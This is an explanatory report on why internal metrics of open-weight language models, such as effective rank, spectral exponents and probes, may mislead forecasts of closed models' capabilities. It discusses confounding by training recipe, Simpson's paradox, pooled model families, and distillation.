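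Selection on capability alone can also create a misleading correlation. Let M and R each be 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and let capability be Y = M + R. Suppose developers withhold every model with M = R = 1. Among the models they release, M and R then have a correlation of −0.5. Average capability is only half a point higher at M = 1 than at M = 0, compared with a full point across all models. If developers withhold their best models, a useful metric can therefore look weaker in the open pool than it is.

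König and colleagues say that the decision to publish can create such correlations. Some laboratories privately test many variants of a model on a benchmark and publish only the best score. A high published score is therefore more likely to come from a laboratory that had the resources for many attempts, which makes that laboratory's training choices look better than they are. König and colleagues use "selection bias" only for correlations created in this way, while some older work also uses it for confounding.

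### Does prediction need causal assumptions?

A forecaster might reply that none of this matters for prediction. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm even though it doesn't cause one, and an internal metric could be useful in the same way.

For new models from the same population as the pool, the reply is correct. In the worked example, M contributes 2 points per unit when R is fixed. A forecaster who used this causal slope and assumed an average R would predict 2 × 5 + 4 = 14 for a new open model with M = 5. The fitted line predicts 17, which is the better forecast because it keeps the confounding. Open models with M = 5 have an average R of 1.75, and the line reflects this even if the forecaster doesn't know that R exists.

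To forecast for a different population, the forecaster also has to assume that the relation stays the same. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) explain why data may not settle this, using a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to apply in New York. In one version of the example, New Yorkers are older on average, and age affects how people respond to the treatment. If the trial recorded age, researchers can estimate the effect for each age group and average the estimates using New York's age distribution. In another version, the trial recorded only language skills, which are related to age but don't affect how people respond to the treatment, and which are higher in New York. If skills are higher because New Yorkers are older, the researchers need to adjust the result, but if the ages are the same and New Yorkers learn languages earlier, they should apply it unchanged. Without data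 on age, they can't tell which is true.

An internal metric may be the same kind of stand-in. Suppose a closed model has a higher M than any open one. Two different causes could produce the same value of M. The developer may have given the model more of whatever makes models capable, in which case its capability should be higher too. Or training may have made the same knowledge easier for a linear probe to read, in which case the forecast would be too high.

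Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, conclude that researchers need causal knowledge to identify which mechanisms differ between two populations, even when the forecast makes no causal claim. Comparing data from the two populations is not enough, because changes in different mechanisms can produce the same difference in the data, and populations that work differently can have identical data.

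The objection is partly right. A forecaster need not show that the metric M causes the capability Y, or know every feature of the training recipe that matters. It is enough that E[Y | M], the expected capability at a given value of the metric, is the same for open and closed models. A long record of successful forecasts across both groups would be good evidence for that, but outsiders cannot compile one because they cannot measure M in closed models. They have to argue from what they know about how both groups were trained, and those arguments are causal even if the forecast is purely statistical.

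### What pooling families gains and costs

Forecasters often combine many model families because each family contains only a few models. König and colleagues assess this practice using four kinds of validity, a classification from the social sciences. They apply the classification to studies of how changes to a training recipe affect a model, but most of it also applies to forecasts.

Statistical validity is the reliability of an estimate given the size and noise of the sample. A slope fitted to six models may change considerably when a researcher adds a seventh.

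An association has internal validity if it reflects a real causal effect. Recipe confounding and correlations created by selection both threaten it. A forecast for the pool's own population doesn't need internal validity, just as a barometer can predict a storm without causing it. But a forecaster does need it to argue that a relation will hold in closed models because the metric measures something that produces capability.

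The central question for a forecast of closed models is external validity, meaning whether a finding holds for the training recipe of interest. An effect can be real in every open model family and still be larger, smaller or absent in a closed one.

A study has construct validity if it measures what the researchers meant to study. König and colleagues find that studying existing models does not by itself threaten construct validity, but that using substitute measurements can. For instance, a forecaster who uses benchmark scores in place of missing time horizons could predict the scores correctly and still be wrong about performance on long tasks.

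Pooling families usually improves statistical validity, because more models make the estimate more precise. König and colleagues warn that it can reduce external validity, because the result is an average over the recipes in the pool. That average applies to a particular closed model only if the relation is the same across recipes or the model is typical. In the example with family slopes of 3 and 1, adding more models from both families would make the average slope of 2 more certain, but that slope would still be wrong for both.

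There is evidence that training recipes change such relations. König and colleagues cite work in which the coefficients of scaling laws, which relate loss to model and data size, changed with the training data mix. In other work, conclusions about which data to use reversed when researchers varied other training settings. These results concern performance, not internal metrics, so they show that the problem is real but not how large it would be for a probe or a weight spectrum.

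A forecaster could instead estimate a separate slope for each family, or let the slope depend on recipe features. Both require more models per family, and even K2-Horizon has only six. A forecaster with a few dozen open models therefore has to choose between a precise average and imprecise estimates for particular recipes, and neither includes the closed recipe.

### When an open pool is unbiased

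The conditions for an unbiased forecast are demanding, but some forecasts can meet them. One case is a pool of models selected only on the predictor. Suppose a forecaster plots an internal metric against model size, and researchers leave out some models only because their size makes them expensive to run. The average metric at each remaining size is unaffected, because the plot already accounts for size. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the general result. However, this reasoning doesn't apply above the largest size measured, because a strict size limit leaves no data there.

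A recipe feature also doesn't bias the forecast if it makes no difference to capability once M is known. In the worked example, the coefficient on R would then be 0 instead of 4. If R does matter, the forecast is still unbiased as long as R has the same average in open and closed models at each value of M. Forecasters who know R for both groups can include it in the fit, but closed developers rarely publish such details.

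A developer may also release the smaller members of a family and withhold the largest. If the training recipe is the same apart from size, the small models are a good sample for forecasting the withheld one, and the main risk is in extrapolating to a larger size. König and colleagues cite a case in which DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. That prediction concerned performance, and DeepSeek controlled the recipe. An outsider would have to rely on the developer's claim that nothing else had changed, including the post-training.

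The simplest case is a forecast about open-weight models themselves. A regulator might want to know what these models will be able to do next year, or a research group might want to estimate a newly released model's result on an expensive test. Leaving closed models out of the sample causes no bias here, because the forecast isn't about them. The analysed models still have to represent the open models being forecast, which a sample limited to 70 billion parameters may not do. Forecasts of future releases also assume that the next group of developers will resemble the last, but the leading developers changed almost completely between 2023 and 2026.

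## How training choices and model families distort internal metrics

Researchers can look for recipe confounding by training many models that differ in known ways, or by checking whether a relation found across model families also holds within each family. Both kinds of study have found large distortions, mostly in metrics computed from weights.

### Effective rank in 108 small models

Kulkarni and colleagues trained their 108 models in the style of OLMo, an open family whose developer also publishes its data and code. The models come in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters, with 18 variants of each. The variants form five series, each of which changes one setting, such as the batch size, and keeps most of the others fixed. All five series include the same baseline, so the 18 variants cover 14 distinct combinations of settings.

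The main metric is the effective rank of the unembedding matrix. A matrix's strengths along its different directions are its singular values, σ₁, σ₂, …, σₙ. Dividing each one by their sum gives shares p₁, …, pₙ that add up to 1, and then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

Kulkarni and colleagues divide the result by n, its highest possible value, to get a percentage. For a matrix with four singular values:

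- 1, 1, 1, 1: effective rank = exp(ln 4) = 4, or 100%
- 7, 1, 1, 1: effective rank = exp(0.94) ≈ 2.56, or 64%

Across all 108 models, higher effective rank went with lower loss on text like the training data. The Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the models on the two measures, was −0.70. When Kulkarni and colleagues adjusted for all the training settings, the correlation shrank to −0.13 in one analysis and −0.26 in another. Adding effective rank also did not improve predictions based on size, compute and data. An outsider who had only the finished models might take the unadjusted correlation as good evidence that the metric tracks quality.

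Outsiders are more likely to know a model's size and the amount of training data than its other settings. Controlling for those two alone weakened the correlation to −0.21 with a linear adjustment but left it at −0.72 with a scaling law.

The correlation is fragile because the settings move effective rank and loss in different combinations.

| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss (lower is better) |
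|---|---|---|
| More training text | Rises | Falls |
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises in the smallest models; a moderate increase lowers it in larger ones |
| Higher learning rate | Changes little | Falls in smaller models, rises in larger ones |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of 1% or less | Rises slightly | Rises |
| Same matrix for input and output tokens | Rises | Rises slightly at 4 and 28 million parameters, falls slightly at 75 million |

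A high effective rank would indicate a better model if the developers in a pool differed mainly in how much text they trained on, but a worse one if they differed mainly in the final learning rate (the size of each update to the weights at the end of training).

Even the result for training text is uncertain. To avoid very long training runs, Kulkarni and colleagues also gave the models with more text larger batches, meaning that those models processed more text sequences before each update. Larger batches raise effective rank by themselves. They suggest that in a small batch, common tokens dominate the update and push the rows of the matrix in similar directions, so a few directions hold most of the strength. A large batch would average over more tokens and keep the strength more evenly spread, whether or not the model learns more.

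Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80%. Among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5, it ranged from about 10% to 80%. With one standard design, it rose from 49% at 4 million parameters to 74% at 28 million and 85% at 75 million. Changing the settings can therefore move the metric about as far as making the model 19 times larger. A smooth trend across one developer's models could break when a forecaster adds another developer's model.

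Switching to another text corpus or activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) had little effect, changing effective rank by less than five points. Some undisclosed details of a closed model's recipe may therefore not distort the metric, but a forecaster can't tell in advance which ones would.

Measuring activations instead of weights did not solve the problem. The effective rank of the final layer's activations correlated with loss at +0.77, so here models with a higher rank tended to be worse. Adjusting for the training settings also brought this correlation close to zero (−0.12).

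Kulkarni and colleagues did not change effective rank in isolation, so their results do not rule out an effect on performance. A more direct manipulation suggests that any such effect can be small. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) describes a modified form of weight decay that concentrates a matrix's strength in fewer directions, which makes the model easier to compress. In a language model with 257 million parameters, this method cut the average effective rank of the weight matrices by a factor of 2.17 and raised loss by only 1.10%. However, the average leaves out the unembedding matrix, so the result does not carry over directly to the metric that Kulkarni and colleagues studied.

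The same training setting can have opposite effects on the rank of different matrices. In the 108 models, stronger weight decay raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that it lowers the rank of the attention matrices, which control how a model combines information from different tokens, and that this reduction was associated with better performance, up to a point. Treating high rank as a good sign may therefore be reasonable for one part of a network but wrong for another.

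Effective rank did reveal one weakness that loss did not. Some of the smallest models, trained with little weight decay, had a good loss but an extremely low effective rank. They got much worse when Kulkarni and colleagues quantised them, storing their weights at lower precision to save memory. Effective rank may be more useful for predicting such problems than for predicting general performance.

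Effective rank may also be more strongly related to performance in larger models. After adjustment for settings, the correlation was close to zero at 4 million parameters and −0.48 at 75 million, the only size at which it was statistically significant. Kulkarni and colleagues think the correlation was weaker in small models partly because those models more often had batches above the best size, which kept effective rank high while performance suffered. They also warn against strong conclusions, since each estimate rests on 18 models and uses four or five control variables. Kimi K3 has more than 30,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment, so neither the weak correlations nor their apparent strengthening with size can safely be extrapolated to frontier models.

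Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that these metrics mainly reflect training choices. They recommend comparing effective rank only between models with matched training settings and alongside capability tests. Outsiders cannot make this comparison with a closed model.

### A decline in Pythia that did not recur in OLMo

Earlier research treated low effective rank as a cause of poor performance, but almost all of the evidence came from Pythia. Small Pythia models get worse towards the end of training, a decline known as saturation, and several research groups attributed it to a loss of effective rank in the unembedding matrix.

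Kulkarni and colleagues tested the explanation by training an OLMo-style model with the same configuration as Pythia's 14-million-parameter model. The architectures differed only in that Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward steps of each layer in parallel, while the OLMo model runs them one after the other. Pythia's effective rank dropped sharply near the end of training as its loss rose, but neither change occurred in the OLMo model.

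They then trained the same OLMo design on only 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32. This time effective rank fell much lower, but loss still did not rise, so low effective rank was not enough to cause the decline.

A forecaster who had only Pythia models would have had good reason to treat low effective rank as a warning, but the warning would have been false for OLMo. This effect heterogeneity appeared between two open models of the same size with almost the same configuration.

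A sudden fall in effective rank might still be a sign of trouble, since the fall was abrupt in Pythia but gradual in the OLMo model. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that Pythia's side-by-side layers contribute to the decline, and they note that its unembedding matrix had a much larger top singular value than OLMo's. They did not test either explanation.

### Alpha and Simpson's paradox

Researchers tried to judge models by their weight spectra before today's large language models existed. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) examined hundreds of published models, mostly for images and text, without using any training or test data. Several of their metrics depend on α, an exponent that describes how heavy the tail of the weight spectrum is.

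To find α for one layer, they square the singular values of its weight matrix, which gives eigenvalues λ (up to a constant factor), and plot how common each value is. They then fit a power law to the upper part of this distribution:

density ∝ λ^(−α).

Eigenvalues twice as large are a quarter as common if α is 2 and one-sixteenth as common if α is 4, so a lower α means a heavier tail. Their software starts the tail at the point that gives the best fit. The Alpha metric is the average of α over all layers. According to the theory behind it, a heavier tail shows that the model has learned patterns in the data at many scales, so better models should have a lower Alpha.

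Martin and colleagues also tried weighting each layer's α by the logarithm of that layer's largest eigenvalue. In early tests on four series of image classifiers, the weighted metric explained 89% to 98% of the variation in test error. But each series had only 4 to 19 models, and all the models in a series shared one basic architecture.

A 2020 contest provided a harder test. The organisers released about 150 image classifiers and asked for measures that predict how well a network performs on new data. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) analysed these networks in groups with the same number of layers. The networks within a group differed mainly in settings such as batch size, weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

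One of the contest's two tasks had 54 networks that read house numbers from photographs. In all four groups, Alpha fell as test accuracy rose, as the theory predicts. The groups' rank correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, ranged from −0.25 to −0.87 and averaged −0.63. But when Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, Alpha rose with accuracy instead.

A trend that reverses when groups are combined is called Simpson's paradox. Some invented numbers show how it happens:

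| Network | Alpha | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, A | 2.5 | 84% |
| Shallow, B | 3.0 | 80% |
| Deep, A | 3.5 | 94% |
| Deep, B | 4.0 | 90% |

Within each pair, accuracy falls by 8 points per unit of Alpha. But a line fitted to all four networks rises by 6.4 points per unit, because the deep networks have higher Alpha and higher accuracy. For another deep network with an Alpha of 3.0, the pooled line predicts 85% accuracy, while the line through the two deep networks predicts 98%.

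Martin and Mahoney point out that both trends can be correct, depending on the question. In this example, someone choosing from a mixed collection without knowing any network's depth should prefer a high Alpha, while someone comparing networks of the same depth should prefer a low one. The paradox by itself does not show which trend, if either, is causal.

Forecasters can check for a reversal if they know how to group the models. They can easily read depth from a downloaded model, but not the batch size or dropout used in training. If developers do not publish those settings, a pool of models could contain a reversal that no outsider can detect.

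The metric usually paired with Alpha, the average logarithm of each layer's largest eigenvalue, had the opposite problem. This metric, which measures the overall scale of the weights, rose with accuracy within the groups of the house-number task but fell with accuracy when Martin and Mahoney pooled them. The reversal disappeared when they used the weighted version of Alpha, which combines the two metrics. They think this explains why the weighted version had done well on hundreds of published models.

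However, the combination did badly on the contest's other task, which had 96 networks trained on small photographs of objects. On average, it explained only 9% of the variation in accuracy within groups, compared with 55% for plain Alpha, which showed no reversal in this task. The correction that worked for one pool removed most of the useful information in the other, and a forecaster who knew only the first pool would have had no warning.

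A reversal can come from training settings as well as from mixing networks of different depths. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) describes 200 translation models that varied in size, data and training settings. Metrics of the shape of the weight spectrum showed Simpson's paradox when the pool included models trained with particularly large learning rates. Some unusual training runs may therefore be enough to mislead a forecaster, even if the metric works well for the rest of the pool.

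### 116 models in 15 groups

Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, looked for the same problem in a much more varied collection of 116 models, which process text, images, audio, proteins, DNA and other data. They sorted the models into 15 groups by architecture and training strategy, such as predicting the next token or filling in hidden words. The models in most groups also share a type of data. For example, models that predict the next token in text, proteins and time series form three separate groups.

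The researchers tried to predict robustness rather than capability. For each model, they fitted a linear probe on one dataset, tested it on a different dataset and recorded how far accuracy fell. For image models, the second dataset contained photographs with heavy visual noise. A small drop does not necessarily mean the model is good, because a model that performs at chance on both datasets shows no drop.

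Within each group, Bae and colleagues chose the weight metric that best tracked the drop. They calculated its rank correlation with the drop, leaving out one model at a time, and took the median. They then averaged the absolute values of these medians across groups. The result depended heavily on how finely they divided the models into groups.

| How the models are grouped | Number of groups | Mean absolute correlation |
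|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 | 0.245 |
| By training strategy | 4 | 0.478 |
| By architecture | 8 | 0.745 |
| By architecture and strategy | 15 | 0.824 |
| By architecture and strategy, with parameter count as the only predictor | 15 | 0.686 |

A higher value of the chosen metric went with a larger drop in accuracy in 11 of the 15 groups and a smaller drop in the other four. Some of these differences arise because the groups use different metrics, but the sign of the correlation also changed when the metric stayed the same. Average stable rank, another measure of how evenly a matrix's strength is spread, had a correlation of +0.808 with the accuracy drop in text models similar to BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words. In protein models that learn by filling in hidden parts of a sequence, the correlation was −0.891, so a high value suggested a smaller drop instead of a larger one.

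In audio models, training changed one metric, the variation in weight size between layers, without changing the outcome much. The metric ranged from 0.097 to 0.131 in the wav2vec2 family but was 0.364 in WavLM-base, which has a similar architecture and a different training objective. WavLM-base's accuracy drop was 0.458, well within the wav2vec2 range of 0.375 to 0.522. Adding this model to five wav2vec2 models lowered the correlation between the metric and the accuracy drop from 0.88 to 0.75. When Bae and colleagues pooled 13 audio models with similar architectures, the best metric they found had a correlation of only 0.494.

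### How much of the improvement is real

The rise from 0.245 to 0.824 overstates the value of grouping, for several reasons.

Four of the groups have only five models, and the largest has 16. For two of the groups with five models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to almost 1, so even the sign is uncertain. Choosing the best metric for each group also makes a high correlation more likely to arise by chance. If five models are in random order, an ordinary rank correlation reaches 0.8 in absolute value 13% of the time. With ten independent metrics, at least one would reach it 76% of the time. Real weight metrics aren't independent, so the true probability is lower, but a correlation of 0.8 in a group of five is still weak evidence.

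Leaving out one model at a time does not correct for this, because Bae and colleagues chose the metrics using the results of all the models. They state that their significance tests do not account for that choice. Finer grouping also makes a metric more likely to perform well by chance, because there are more groups, each with fewer models and its own best metric. Part of the steady improvement in the table would therefore appear even if the groups were meaningless.

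Bae and colleagues also removed four models for breaking the pattern in their groups. These included DistilBERT, a smaller model trained on BERT's outputs, and the two smallest members of the ESM-2 protein family. They left a sixteenth group, of five DNA models, out of the main result because its correlation of 0.70 was not statistically significant, although two of the 15 groups they kept were not significant either.

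The pooled correlation of 0.245 probably understates how well the metrics work across families. The calculation ranks accuracy drops on noisy photographs against drops on protein data, and Bae and colleagues acknowledge that drops on different kinds of data are not comparable. The correlation could therefore be low even if a metric worked the same way in every family.

Parameter count is a useful benchmark because anyone can look it up and it involves no choice among metrics. It averages 0.686, so the weight metrics add 0.138 to what size already provides. In six of the 15 groups, parameter count matches or beats the chosen metric. In two of those six, both rank all five models perfectly, so the metric adds nothing to size.

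The chosen metric has its largest advantages over parameter count in the protein group (0.891 against 0.149) and the BERT-style text group (0.808 against 0.299). These are two of the three groups from which Bae and colleagues removed models that broke the pattern. The metrics may well carry information beyond size, but the apparent evidence for this is strongest in two of the most heavily selected groups.

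The sign of the correlation in the protein group is in doubt. The paper reports −0.891, but another comparison in it, based on an earlier list of protein models, gives +0.750 for what appears to be the same metric. Bae and colleagues have since added two models from another family, AMPLIFY. Because the group has only 11 models, changing a few may have been enough to reverse the correlation.

The study's closest thing to a real forecast also involved AMPLIFY. Before testing the 350-million-parameter version, Bae and colleagues recorded a prediction that it would be fragile. A trend fitted to ESM-2 models, in which size explained 94% of the variation, predicted an accuracy drop of about 0.53. The actual drop was 0.13, the smallest in the comparison. Robustness fell slightly with size in ESM-2 but rose steeply with size in AMPLIFY, which Bae and colleagues attribute to design differences, including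 how the models track token positions. Using three other sets of reference models did not correct the forecast.

Bae and colleagues count AMPLIFY as a case where the metric predicted the right direction, because the version with the higher stable rank was more robust. With only two versions, a random guess would get the order right half the time. A more demanding test used 11 models of EEG data (recordings of electrical activity in the brain). The researchers recorded the metric and its expected direction beforehand, and the correlation was 0.822. But the 11 models exclude LUNA-base, which had the smallest accuracy drop of all the EEG models despite a high value on the metric.

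None of this justifies the pooled approach. In both the audio models and the failed AMPLIFY forecast, relations did not carry over between models that most researchers would consider closely related. It is still uncertain whether dividing models into groups makes forecasts reliable, and 0.824 is much too optimistic an estimate of their reliability.

### Applying these findings to closed models

The experiment on effective rank, the contest analysis and the 116-model study use different metrics to predict different outcomes (loss, test accuracy and robustness), so their results can't be averaged into a single correction for recipe effects. All three show that a relation can look strong in one set of models and weaken, vanish or reverse in another. Kulkarni and colleagues provide the best evidence on causes, because they changed the training settings themselves. The other two studies show similar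 instability across larger differences in design, but they cannot separate all the possible causes.

The three show that differences in training recipes can bias a forecast for a closed model. Because none of them compares open models with closed ones, they don't show how large the bias would be or whether it would make the forecast too high or too low.

The models are also far from the current frontier. The experiment on effective rank stopped at 75 million parameters, and the contest networks were image classifiers with at most 13 layers. The largest text model in the 116-model study was a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. The text models were older systems such as GPT-2, BERT and Pythia, which lacked the extensive post-training of current assistants, so these studies don't show how reinforcement learning changes the metrics.

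Most of the findings concern weight spectra. The accuracy of linear probes and the similarity between models' representations could be more or less stable than these spectra. The results for final-layer activations suggest that using activations does not by itself make a metric reliable, but they come from the same very small models and concern effective rank, not the properties that probes detect.

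Fitting the relation only on open models of the same kind as the target may not avoid the problem. For a new type of data, Bae and colleagues recommend using at least four reference models from the same group to establish the direction of the relation. Outsiders may reasonably assume that a closed chatbot is a transformer trained to predict the next token, but that description is so broad that it also fits GPT-2. AMPLIFY and ESM-2 also belonged to the same group, yet the forecast from one to the other failed because of design details that closed developers often don't disclose.

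## Distillation and shared ancestry among open models

Distillation can distort a forecast from open-weight models in two ways. It may change how an internal metric relates to capability. It also makes models from different developers more alike, so a pool of them holds less independent information than the same number of unrelated models would.

The word covers two procedures. In the original method, from 2015, a student model learns to match the probability that its teacher gives to every possible next token. Training minimises the average over many texts of

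Σ p_teacher × ln(p_teacher / p_student),

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The interfaces that closed developers sell don't reveal enough for this, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Other developers can only collect the text that a closed model writes and train their own model to predict it. The text shows which words the teacher produced but not how probable the alternatives were, so it constrains the student less.

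### Why equal answers need not mean equal internals

A student model can match all of its teacher's output probabilities and still differ from it internally. Suppose a model's last internal state consists of two numbers, and its unembedding matrix acts equally strongly on both, with singular values of 1 and 1. The effective rank is then 2, the maximum. Making the first number seven times smaller and the matrix's action on it seven times stronger leaves every output the same, but the singular values become 7 and 1, and the effective rank falls to about 1.46, or 73% of the maximum. Many language models multiply each number by a learned scale just before this matrix, so training can produce such a difference without changing the outputs.

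This problem affects linear probes less, because researchers fit a new probe for each model and the probe's weights can undo the rescaling. The probe's accuracy can still change if the student drops information that the teacher had but that the answers did not require.

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) reports that training a deliberately corrupted language model to match a teacher model's output probabilities brought its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to about 1.01 times the reference value. However, its internal representation was no better aligned with the teacher's than before.

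The same gap can appear in behaviour that a benchmark doesn't cover. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) cites a study of code models in which students kept their conventional accuracy but had performance drops up to 285% larger under adversarial attack. A forecaster who treats a benchmark score as capability may therefore misjudge a distilled model even before measuring its internals.

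### Why the direction of the error is unknown

Suppose that models trained without a teacher score 10 points per unit of a metric M, and that closed models follow the same rule. If distillation passes on answers but little of the structure behind them, an open student model might score 50 with an M of only 3. A forecaster with data only from such students would predict a score of 50 for a closed model with M = 3, but its true score would be 30.

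Distillation could also have the opposite effect, for example if a teacher's worked solutions are a cleaner source of structure than ordinary web text. A student might then score 50 with an M of 7. The forecast for a closed model with M = 7 would be 50, but its true score would be 70.

If only the stronger open models were distilled, distillation would also be a case of recipe confounding, and the forecast error could grow with extrapolation. If the closed model were distilled in the same way as the open ones, there might be no error. The forecaster therefore needs to know which models were distilled, from what, and how distillation affects the metric.

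### Evidence that open models learned from closed ones

Some of the evidence of distillation comes from the developers' own papers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material for smaller Qwen models.

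The largest figures on distillation come from the companies and governments that object to it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract its models' capabilities. It counted over 16 million exchanges: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and request metadata, which can show who asked for what but are weaker evidence of how much of the material went into a finished model. Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for export controls that it has long supported.

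In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies already accused. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies also list the closed models they say each company used, but these lists need careful reading. For example, they say that DeepSeek used 12 models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only that August, so the original R1 can't have been trained on GPT-5's outputs.

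Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that the government considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Lambert estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, a substantial amount compared with the 20 billion in the fine-tuning set for the open model Olmo 3. Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible.

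In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) of the AI company Zyphra argues that teacher-written text mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own attempts instead of a teacher's. Beren points out that DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model without any such starting text, though less efficiently.

Lambert and the agencies disagree about Claude Fable 5's role in training Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train the model. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that, given the timeline, Fable 5 likely had no impact. The agencies give no figure for the Fable 5 data, and Lambert is reasoning from release dates and general knowledge of training, so a forecaster can't safely classify Kimi K3 as either distilled from Fable 5 or independent of it.

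Closed developers also use distillation, so it doesn't neatly separate open models from closed ones. Anthropic says that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Lambert thinks Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus checkpoints. A closed developer has its teacher's weights, so it can train the student to match the teacher's full output probabilities. Open and closed models may therefore differ more in the teacher, method and stage of training used for distillation than in whether they are distilled at all. Outsiders rarely know any of these details for a closed model.

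### Matched behaviour, different readability

To learn whether distillation changes a model's internals, researchers need models that behave alike but learned the behaviour in different ways. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built such a set in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave each of 61 models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless habits: treating eight false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military.

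They used seven training methods. Six trained a finished model further on example conversations, invented documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated text mixed in. The seventh worked the habit into the answer pairs of the model's original post-training. They then made 96 students by training fresh models on conversations written by a model with the habit. They paired teachers built on OLMo 2 only with students built on Gemma 3, and vice versa, because models that start from the same weights can pass on traits through hidden patterns in text.

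A habit that a model shows more often is easier to find, whatever the training method, so Szablewski and colleagues measured how often each model showed its habit on a fixed set of relevant prompts. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the models showed their habits at similar rates. On new prompts, the rates for almost all the trained versions of a habit were within six percentage points of the rate for a reference version. The researchers tried to match each student to its teacher in the same way. They also confirmed that the habits seldom appeared on unrelated prompts (0.14% of the time in trained models and 0.24% in students), and dropped a group of submarine models whose habit another language model could guess from ordinary output.

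The main internal test used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The activations came from prompts that had nothing to do with the habit. The oracles' answers led an investigator to the right habit 41.1% of the time in the trained models but only 16.3% in their students. Results for students varied greatly with how the teacher had learned the habit:

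| How the teacher learned the habit | Habit identified in students |
|---|---|
| Example conversations | 28.9% |
| Invented documents | 21.7% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

Two models can therefore behave almost identically but give very different results on an internal measurement. This doesn't establish that distillation hides structure in general, because models that acquired the habit during ordinary post-training, with no teacher, scored only 10.8%, below the average student. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual planted habits are easy to read partly because the training text is stylistically odd, whereas students learn from their teachers' normal writing. If so, much of the gap arises because the teachers are unusually easy to read.

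Random variation probably does not explain the differences between training methods, because retraining the cake-baking models with the data in a different order changed the results much less than changing the method did. But which method gave the most readable model depended on the habit and sometimes on the base model, so a forecaster could not apply one correction to all distilled models. The habits are also narrow, and the models are tiny by current standards. A general ability used across many tasks may leave a more consistent internal trace than a preference for Italian food.

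### How distillation rearranges a model

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) looked for the components that GPT-2 and its distilled version, DistilGPT2, use to continue a sequence of numbers embedded in short sentences. They disabled attention heads, which move information between tokens, one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct number over a wrong one fell.

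| Job of the disabled head | Fall in teacher | Fall in student |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Carrying them to the last token | 42% | 73% |
| Working out the next number | 35% | 78% |

GPT-2, the teacher, spread each job over several components, while DistilGPT2, the student, depended heavily on one. The student had also merged the work of two of the teacher's feed-forward layers into one and had no counterpart to a head that detects repeated items. But DistilGPT2 has half as many layers as GPT-2, and 82 million parameters to its 124 million. The experiment didn't include an undistilled model of the student's size, so it can't separate the effect of distillation from that of shrinking the network. Haskins and Adams attribute the student's fragility to its smaller number of parameters.

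Haskins and Adams also scored how closely each student's important components matched its teacher's, with 1 as a perfect match. On a version of the task with number words, GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.94 although their performance differed by 5.53 units. BERT and DistilBERT differed by only 0.66 units but scored 0.84. Haskins and Adams conclude that similar performance doesn't imply similar internals. The BERT pair is a weak example, though, because on average the two models rated the wrong answer above the right one. Two models can fail equally for different reasons, so this pair is little evidence about models that both succeed.

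In larger models, distillation from a reasoning model appears to add new structure. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of internal features for two models and records how strongly each model uses them. Most of the 32,768 features were shared, but some belonged almost entirely to the distilled model, including features for checking a calculation or stopping to reconsider. Removing reasoning features like these made words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" less likely in the distilled model but barely affected the original.

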